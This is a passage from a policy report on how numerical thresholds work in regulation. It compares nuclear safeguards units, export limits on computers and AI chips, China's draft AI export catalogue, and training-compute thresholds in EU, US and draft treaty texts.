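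The factor of 5 makes sense in light of the 1961 rules, which exempted a state's material from safeguards up to the equivalent of 200 grams of fully enriched uranium. The 1965 revision raised that limit fivefold, to 1 kilogram, and multiplying by 5 cancelled the increase for uranium enriched below 20 percent.

| Material | Free of safeguards under the 1961 rules | Can be exempt since 1965 | One effective kilogram |
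|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 4 percent | 125 kg | 125 kg | 625 kg |
| Uranium at 20 percent | 5 kg | 5 kg | 25 kg |
| Uranium at 90 percent | 0.25 kg | 1.1 kg | 1.2 kg |
| Plutonium | 0.2 kg | 1 kg | 1 kg |

The revision therefore relaxed the limit only for the most sensitive materials. The change was smaller than it looks in the table, because a state with between 200 grams and 1 kilogram previously had to send only one routine report a year and received no routine inspections. The Board can raise the exemption limits for all states, but the model text does not mention lowering them.

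### One tonne of uranium in three units

The American "formula quantity", which Cochran and Paine cited in their case for lower SQs, is another weighting. For uranium it is 5 kilograms of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to less than 20 percent does not count. The table applies all three measures to 1,000 kilograms of uranium.

| Enrichment | Uranium-235 | Effective kilograms | SQs | Formula quantities |
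|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 40 kg | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 19.75 percent | 197.5 kg | 39 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 20 percent | 200 kg | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| 90 percent | 900 kg | 810 | 36 | 180 |

When enrichment rises from 19.75 to 20 percent, the number of effective kilograms rises by 2.5 percent, in line with the very small change in the material. The number of SQs triples, and the number of formula quantities rises from zero to 40. From 20 to 90 percent, however, effective kilograms increase twentyfold, while the other two measures increase only 4.5 times because they count uranium-235 alone.

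The difference affects what an operator gains by diluting uranium. Suppose a state has 100 kilograms at 90 percent, which is 81 effective kilograms or 3.6 SQs. Mixing in about 363 kilograms of natural uranium produces 463 kilograms at 20 percent. This lowers the total to about 18.5 effective kilograms but raises the number of SQs slightly, to 3.7, because natural uranium contains some uranium-235. With another 6 kilograms of natural uranium, the mixture drops to 19.75 percent and counts as only 1.2 SQs. The number of effective kilograms falls with each step of the dilution, whereas nearly all the reduction in SQs comes from the last few kilograms of natural uranium.

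The three measures also value plutonium differently relative to uranium-235. A kilogram of plutonium counts as 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in the American formula and about 3.1 in the SQ table, as long as the uranium is enriched above 20 percent. In effective kilograms, it counts as only 1.1 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment. A negotiator who thought plutonium was more dangerous than uranium would find that ratio too low.

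### What a weighting assumes

To add plutonium to uranium, or one kind of computing to another, negotiators have to decide how much of the first does the same harm as a given amount of the second. They also have to leave out some properties. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram whether it is pure metal or in highly radioactive used fuel, which is much harder to handle. The model agreement compensates by giving reactors a separate allowance and by instructing inspectors to consider the material's form and accessibility when they decide how much of an allowance to use.

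Operators can also arrange their affairs around a weighted limit. The drafters anticipated some of the ways:

- A plant could keep little material on site while processing a great deal, so the rules use the larger of stock and annual throughput. They calculate throughput at the plant's nominal capacity.
- An exporter could divide a shipment, so the notice rule adds up successive shipments to the same country within three months.

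An exporter could still evade the shipment rule's requirement for advance notice by sending 0.9 effective kilograms to each of two countries, or by waiting more than three months between consignments. But the state would have to report the change in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month.

A state could also divide its material between sites. Two laboratories with 4.5 kilograms of plutonium each would both fall below the 5-kilogram line and receive at most one routine inspection a year, although together they would hold more than one SQ. The IAEA's 1993 goal of detecting the loss of one SQ from all of a state's facilities combined was partly a response to this kind of risk. But splitting a large plutonium plant would increase the inspection allowance, because it rises with the square root of the amount of material. Two plants with 4,000 kilograms each have a combined allowance of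 about 3,790 man-days, compared with 2,680 for one plant with 8,000.

### Why inspectors plan by significant quantity

The effective kilogram is a poor guide to whether a loss would matter. Five effective kilograms could be 5 kilograms of plutonium (0.6 SQ) or 50 tonnes of natural uranium (5 SQs), which would need a great deal of processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. Inspectors therefore use the SQ and the detection times to decide how much to check.

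The effective kilogram suits a legal limit better than the SQ. A government can calculate its allowance from its own records, without any knowledge of weapons, and can be confident that the result will not change when experts revise their opinions. The figures are also hard to change. The IAEA and a state can agree to amend the inspection allowances if the Board finds the change reasonable, but redefining the unit would require amending each state's agreement, with that state's consent. The IAEA could change the SQs without amending any agreement, because the glossary that lists them "has no legal status".

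The two measures can conflict. At 20 percent enrichment, 5 effective kilograms equals 125 kilograms of uranium, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or exactly one SQ. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much fresh high-enriched uranium within a month, yet paragraph 79 entitles it to only one routine inspection a year. It would have to rely on seals and cameras for the other eleven months, or persuade the state to accept more visits than the agreement requires.

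## Export limits on computers, chips and AI technologies

Governments have also used numerical thresholds to limit computing exports for more than thirty years. They started with whole computers and added AI chips in 2022, and in October 2026 China proposed limits on AI models and agents. Computers improve much faster than carbon fibre or machine tools, so the history of these controls is the closest precedent for what happens to a compute threshold after a government adopts it.

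### Computers measured in MTOPS

In the early 1990s the United States and its allies began to use "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to define which computers were controlled. The formula took each processor's maximum calculating rate and adjusted it for word length, the number of bits the processor handles at a time. A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half.

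From January 1996 the American limit depended on the buyer as well as the machine. For sales to the fifty "tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, a computer needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian. The exporter had to work out which limit applied. That year Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without a licence.

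Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. It also required the president to justify each increase in that figure and then wait 180 days, a period it later cut to 60. The limits for tier 3 rose as follows.

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
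| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every eleven months. The computer limits followed what buyers could get elsewhere, whereas the NSG bases its figures on what a weapons programme needs.

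Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), doubted the evidence for the 1995 decision, which relied heavily on a Stanford University study of the computer market. In 1998 GAO's *Export Controls* reported that American manufacturers had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign competitors, and that tier 3 countries apparently could not buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction.

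The administration justified the 2002 increase by arguing that much faster machines would soon be common. According to IT World Canada, it told Congress that systems with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would become widely available early that year. The law also required the president to assess the military uses of the decontrolled machines and the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis, because the president's report had focused on availability. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

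### Replacing the measure

MTOPS measured a computer's theoretical performance, which, as GAO pointed out in 1998, was not its actual performance on a given task. Raising the limit could not fix this weakness. Buyers could also exceed the limit by connecting machines that were individually below it. In December 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that the measure was "outdated and invalid".

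GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to deal with these shortcomings. The department's technical advisory committee then set up a panel of government and industry representatives to design a replacement formula. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on the new formula in December 2005. The United States adopted it on 24 April 2006, more than five years after GAO called the old one invalid.

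The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, multiplies three numbers for each processor and adds up the results:

performance = 64-bit floating-point operations per clock cycle × clock cycles per second × weight

Computer performance is measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations a second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of purpose-built supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. An ordinary processor of that time, completing two operations per cycle at 2.4 billion cycles a second, scored 2 × 2.4 × 10⁹ × 0.3 operations a second, or about 0.0014 weighted teraflops. A machine needed roughly 520 of these processors to reach the first limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops.

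Governments have since raised that limit to 70. The formula also ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. That was reasonable when the worry was scientific simulation, but developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, so a chip could be excellent for AI and score almost zero.

### Scoring an AI chip

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a separate control for AI chips going to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions: a processing score of at least 4,800, and a data transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is now called total processing performance (TPP):

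TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

Multiply-accumulate means multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. Manufacturers already count it as two operations, so anyone can calculate a score from a data sheet. For the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when the rule came out:

- at 16 bits: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
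- at 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so the weighted score stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

Nvidia's older A100 scored 4,992 and transferred exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it only just met both conditions for needing a licence. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same computing performance but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. Slower links are a disadvantage when thousands of chips train one model together, but Chinese companies could still buy chips that scored more than three times the limit.

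BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the transfer rate altogether and adding performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip is in the most restricted category if it has:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A second category, with lighter procedures, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

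The density measure prevents manufacturers from evading the performance limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. If a manufacturer divided the design into four chips, each would score about 3,950, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could reconnect them. But each chip would still have a density of about 19, because the area shrinks along with the performance. The old computer limits had no such protection against clusters.

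The table applies both rules to eight Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds.

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | Data centres in China | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | Data centres | 15,800 | 19 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | Data centres in China | 15,800 | 19 | Free | Controlled |
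| L40 | Data centres | 2,900 | 4.8 | Free | Controlled (second category) |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,290 | 8.7 | Free | Controlled |
| RTX 4090 D | Games in China | 4,710 | 7.7 | Not yet on sale | Free |
| H20 | Data centres in China | 2,370 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Free |

Nvidia designed the last two after the 2023 rule. The H20's score is about 1 percent below 2,400, where the second category begins, and its density is just under 3.2. Danfoss's 590-hertz motor drives and reactor fuel at 19.75 percent also fall just below a threshold, but Nvidia designed chips to do this twice in little more than a year.

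### Designed or marketed for data centres

The RTX 4090 D has a higher total processing performance (TPP) and performance density than the L40, but only the L40 needs clearance. The rule exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker has not "designed or marketed" it for data centres. If Nvidia marketed the RTX 4090 D for data centres, the card's performance density of 7.7 would put it in the most restricted category, even though the chip had not changed.

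This wording resembles the trigger list's "especially designed or prepared" test, with two improvements. Officials can check how a chip is marketed by reading brochures and price lists, whereas a design engineer's purpose may be recorded only in company files. The exemption also has a ceiling, so calling a powerful chip a game card does not exempt it. The RTX 4090, for example, was over that ceiling. However, the wording does not stop a buyer from filling a data centre with game cards.

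In January 2025 BIS began requiring companies that manufacture chips for others to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list or they can rebut the presumption in another way, for example by showing that the chip has a low transistor count. The November 2026 rule narrows those other options depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. 刘's *计算机行业事件点评：美国对华AI限制再升级 关注国产算力产业链* (2026), a note for the Chinese broker Guohai Securities, concludes that designers in restricted countries can no longer rely on transistor counts and will need a place on BIS's approved list.

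### Controls on chips below the limits

Nvidia's H20 chip was within every limit in the 2023 rule, but in April 2025 the American government told the company that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. This was a catch-all control, which applied because the government had notified the exporter. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, largely for chips it could no longer sell.

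Officials had a technical reason to distrust TPP. It measures how fast a chip does arithmetic, but the speed of running a trained model often depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. Like the effective kilogram, TPP leaves out properties that can matter a great deal for some uses.

Other end-use rules apply to goods that have no score. Since October 2022, an exporter has needed a licence for any American item, listed or not, if it knows the item will help to make chips at a Chinese factory that produces advanced ones. The rule defines such a factory by figures that include a manufacturing process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below for logic chips. A pump or spare part can therefore need a licence because of what the customer makes. In May 2025, BIS added that chips may need a licence if the exporter knows a developer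 will use them to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or for Chinese military intelligence.

### From single chips to total amounts

A limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from ordering many chips just below that limit. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips, with new controls on the parameters of closed AI models. Most countries would have received a national allocation of about 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to some 50,000 H100s. The rule also exempted small orders, up to a total of 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer. The 1974 trigger list had similarly used annual amounts for graphite and heavy water.

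After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But officials kept returning to the idea. Bloomberg and other outlets reported in March 2026, according to Fudan University, that BIS had considered sorting buyers by how much computing power they wanted, with the lightest treatment for orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. BIS withdrew that proposal before publishing it.

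The administration had meanwhile relaxed its policy on China. It let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025, and in January 2026 it stopped refusing licences by default for certain stronger chips. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that applications now get case-by-case review if the exporter certifies, among other things, that American customers have enough supply, that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, and that safeguards against misuse through remote access are in place. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies.

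The 4,800 figure still determines whether a chip needs a licence, but exporters now have a realistic chance of getting one for chips up to a ceiling more than four times as high. A government can therefore change how strict a threshold is in practice while keeping the same number, much as the NSG did when it made its exception for India.

### Remote use

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it has not imported by renting them in another country over the internet. Since November 2023, advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China have required a licence, wherever those companies operate. BIS (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, although it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The requirement did not cover chips sold to a Malaysian-owned data centre with Chinese customers.

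The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers such data centres. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it to stop companies from getting round the shipment limits through remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

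That is about 760 H100s. The drafters anticipated two ways around the limit:

- **Splitting the chips between sites.** The limit applies to "linked data centers" together if their operator networks them to share resources and balance work as a single facility.
- **Changing the customer later.** The rule also covers a transfer or change of use after the original export, even if the company that now has the chips was not party to the sale.

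The second provision addresses the problem of the inverter resold to an enrichment plant. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt, but 刘 notes that a system that can also generate text or images is not automatically exempt.

The limit is on speed, so it does little to restrict the size of a training run. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A customer just below the limit, running its chips at full speed, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁵ in five months. A treaty that restricted individual runs would need to require records of how long each customer used the chips and for what.

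The rule also depends on the operator knowing who its customers are. A Chinese developer could rent through an intermediary, and officials would have to trace the ownership, as they do with front companies in the nuclear trade. Perhaps for that reason, the rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. It exempts qualifying American companies there if the exporter reports the sales. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

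### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing export catalogue, according to the announcement in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The catalogue regulates technology that Chinese companies want to take abroad. It bans the export of technologies listed as prohibited and requires a licence to export those listed as restricted.

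The draft defines its prohibited AI items mainly by data and purpose. They include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) designed for national defence or critical infrastructure, and technology for generating malicious code with AI (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

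The draft relies much more on numbers for restricted items. The table gives the main ones, as reported by 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews.

| Technology | Restricted if it meets |
|---|---|
| Large models | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ operations of compute; at least 2 trillion parameters; capability among the world's top ten |
| Agents: planning | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing up the task and 90 percent success on the subtasks |
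| Agents: teamwork | At least 60 agents working at once, with 85 percent consistency and no more than twice a single agent's completion time |
| Agents: use of tools | At least 200 outside tools, with 90 percent accuracy in choosing them and 90 percent success in combining three or more |
| Computing clusters | Technology for connecting and managing more than 10,000 accelerator chips |

The draft restricts large models trained on "important" data, which is less sensitive than the "core" data in the prohibited list, and sets no size threshold for them. It also restricts designs for AI processors and memory chips that meet conditions such as a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or below.

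An agent that meets the performance figures moves from restricted to prohibited if its maker built it only or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft uses performance to decide whether a technology is sensitive and purpose to decide how strictly to treat it. NSG governments similarly assess the end use of a listed machine, but they usually leave that assessment to the licensing officer.

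The top-ten criterion rises automatically as models improve, so no committee has to revise it, which solves a problem that every computing limit has had since 1995. But a developer can't know in advance whether a planned model will qualify, because that depends on who does the ranking and may change when a competitor releases something better. The percentages for agents pose a similar problem, since an agent may succeed on 90 percent of easy subtasks and 40 percent of hard ones. The NSG's machine-tool entry avoids this by specifying a standard test. The companies that officials consulted on the draft now mainly want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026).

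Two Chinese lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that officials had adjusted some AI entries over several months to keep up with the industry. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry has promised to keep making such adjustments and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

### What the Chinese draft exempts

The draft controls the transfer of technology out of China but leaves most sales of AI services alone. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, but letting foreign customers use it over the internet does not. The ministry also excludes apps and small versions that run on a user's own device, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). China's draft treats remote use of models as ordinary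 trade, presumably because the customer never gets a copy, while the American rule of November controls remote use of chips.

Technology already made public through open release or academic papers is also exempt, which removes much of what the parameter figure would otherwise cover. 荣 names Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The exemption protects the open versions of the first two, so only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, clearly faces the restriction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but its developer has published it in full.

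Companies that want to release a restricted model openly would get an automatic licence. The ministry offers the same treatment for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and chip production at foreign factories. These exemptions make sense if the aim is to keep control of valuable technology without damaging Chinese business, but they would make less sense in a treaty against dangerous AI, because anyone can copy a published model, which makes it impossible to recall.

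Meta's deal to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, helps explain why ownership matters so much in the draft. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Under interim rules that began with the October announcement, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. Exports already under way must also be registered. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing within a week.

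## Training-compute thresholds in laws and draft treaties

A training-compute threshold applies to the total number of operations, whereas chip controls do not limit how long a buyer runs its hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, identifies the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as the first to take effect. The European Union and California have since adopted their own, and several groups have drafted treaties with much lower thresholds.

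### The figures in law

| Law | Figure (FLOP) | What it triggers | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through official guidelines | 10²³ | Basic duties for general-purpose models, such as transparency and copyright rules | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
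| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce, until the order's revocation |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public safety information and incident reports | State legislature |

None of these laws bans training above its threshold. In the EU, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The rules began to apply in August 2025 and enforcement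 started a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The lower European figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The figure applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute.

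Out-Law News described a preliminary rule under which a company that modifies someone else's model would become responsible for a systemic-risk model if its modifications used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulators knew of no modification that large at the time.

The American order counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

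California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered modified versions of such models if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets no minimum training cost for the model and counts later fine-tuning toward the compute total. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definition by January 2027 and every year after.

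Congress has not replaced the federal order with a law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

### How to count the operations

The EU's total includes computation from activities "intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment", a phrase in the act's preamble. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend counting everything that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the finished model, with specific exclusions. They describe two ways to estimate the total, which in their usual form are:

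- **From the hardware:** number of chips × seconds of use × top speed × utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that the chips actually achieve
- **From the model:** about 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens, the small pieces of text in the training data

The 6 in the second formula represents roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

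The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to estimate its training compute both ways. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main training took about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, which could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at their full 16-bit speed. The two estimates agree if the chips achieved about 35 percent of that speed.

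The result in this example also depends on the counting rule. If a regulator counted all 671 billion parameters, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold instead of well below it. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because a large difference could reveal a mistake or a false declaration. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

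Some cases remain difficult. If a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, for example, regulators would have to decide whether the large model's compute counts towards the smaller model's total. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply with the rule but avoid its purpose. They found no standard method that works for all types of model and training.

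### Whether the European figure should rise or fall

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They thought the lower threshold would include older models that probably posed no systemic risk. In their view, regulators should use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, or setting it automatically at, for example, a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

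But they also acknowledged that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a threshold meant to capture a fixed level of capability. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that continued for two years, a threshold tied to the largest run would rise 16- to 25-fold, from 10²⁵ to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a threshold tied to capability would have to fall ninefold over the same period, from 10²⁵ to about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

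France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission can revise the threshold without reopening the whole act, and it listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

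Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months. The EU amended the act that July (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), but the updated text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission had apparently not changed it by early December. A regulator can leave a threshold unchanged for years even when it has a simple procedure for revising it.

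### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴ FLOP. These thresholds are far lower because the agreement aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A run just over 10²⁴ FLOP would face only the basic duties in the EU and would be at about a hundredth of the threshold in California's law.

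A third limit, of 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its initial training. The draft treats all new training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues thought governments could still prevent large modifications.

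Before approving a run, inspectors must check its size and confirm that the developer uses only methods on an approved list, which the agreement's technical body maintains. The body can agree in advance to small changes during training, ask for saved copies of the model, and order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities. *Article IV*, another version of the same provision, is more lenient. A developer may go ahead if the international body has not replied within 30 days, although the body can extend its review as often as it likes. The version by Scher and colleagues does not allow a developer to go ahead without a reply, because the American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing.

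Changing the thresholds also depends on those two countries, the first members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The head of the technical body can propose a change, or impose one immediately if waiting would create a security risk. An emergency change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either country can veto it.

This procedure is much faster than the NSG's, but the thresholds are likely to become too loose if the two countries disagree. Suppose a new training method makes a 10²⁴ FLOP training run dangerous and the head of the technical body cuts the limit to 10²³. If one country objects, the limit returns to 10²⁴ within a month, even though the new method is still available.

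### Why those numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP more fully. The institute wanted to allow the most advanced AI that would not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, but it had no way to calculate where that limit was: "How high is too high? Unfortunately, nobody knows." The paper calls the choice a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement.

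They considered using scaling laws, but thought forecasts based on them might become useful only after an agreement had stopped most progress in algorithms and data quality. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's compute and its error in predicting text. Developers use them to estimate a large model's performance from small experiments. But the relationships assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and a lower prediction error doesn't directly indicate what a model can do in the world.

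They therefore set the threshold slightly below the training compute of some capable models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The authors did not consider the most advanced models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but they suspected that some dangerous capabilities were close. They compared the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

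This is a reasonable argument for choosing a low number, but it doesn't favour 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 3 × 10²⁴. The authors accept this, describing the figures in the draft as guesses that need more study and saying they are not committed to them.

Practical concerns also limited how low the thresholds could be set. Inspectors would notice 100,000 chips working on a 10²⁶ FLOP run much more easily than 1,000 chips working on a 10²⁴ FLOP run. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would also cost only around a million dollars, so many organisations could afford to break a limit set that low.

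### Checking the two-year figure

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft would leave unmonitored, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be an unprecedentedly long training run. The figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation:

- combined speed: 16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second
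- time: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 731 days

The figure is therefore correct under its assumptions, and 16-bit arithmetic at full utilisation gives the same result. But no real training run achieves full utilisation. The table shows how this changes the time.

| Arithmetic | Utilisation | Days to 10²² FLOP | Days to 10²³ FLOP | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 50% | 15 | 146 | 1,463 |
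| 16-bit | 35%, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 209 | 2,090 |
| 8-bit | 50%, as in the draft | 7 | 73 | 731 |
| 8-bit | 35% | 10 | 105 | 1,045 |
| 4-bit, on newer chips | 50% | 4 | 37 | 366 |

DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so it achieved only about 17 percent of its chips' top 8-bit speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A small cluster might do better because its chips spend less time exchanging data, but a monitoring agency would still be cautious in assuming 50 percent at 8 bits.

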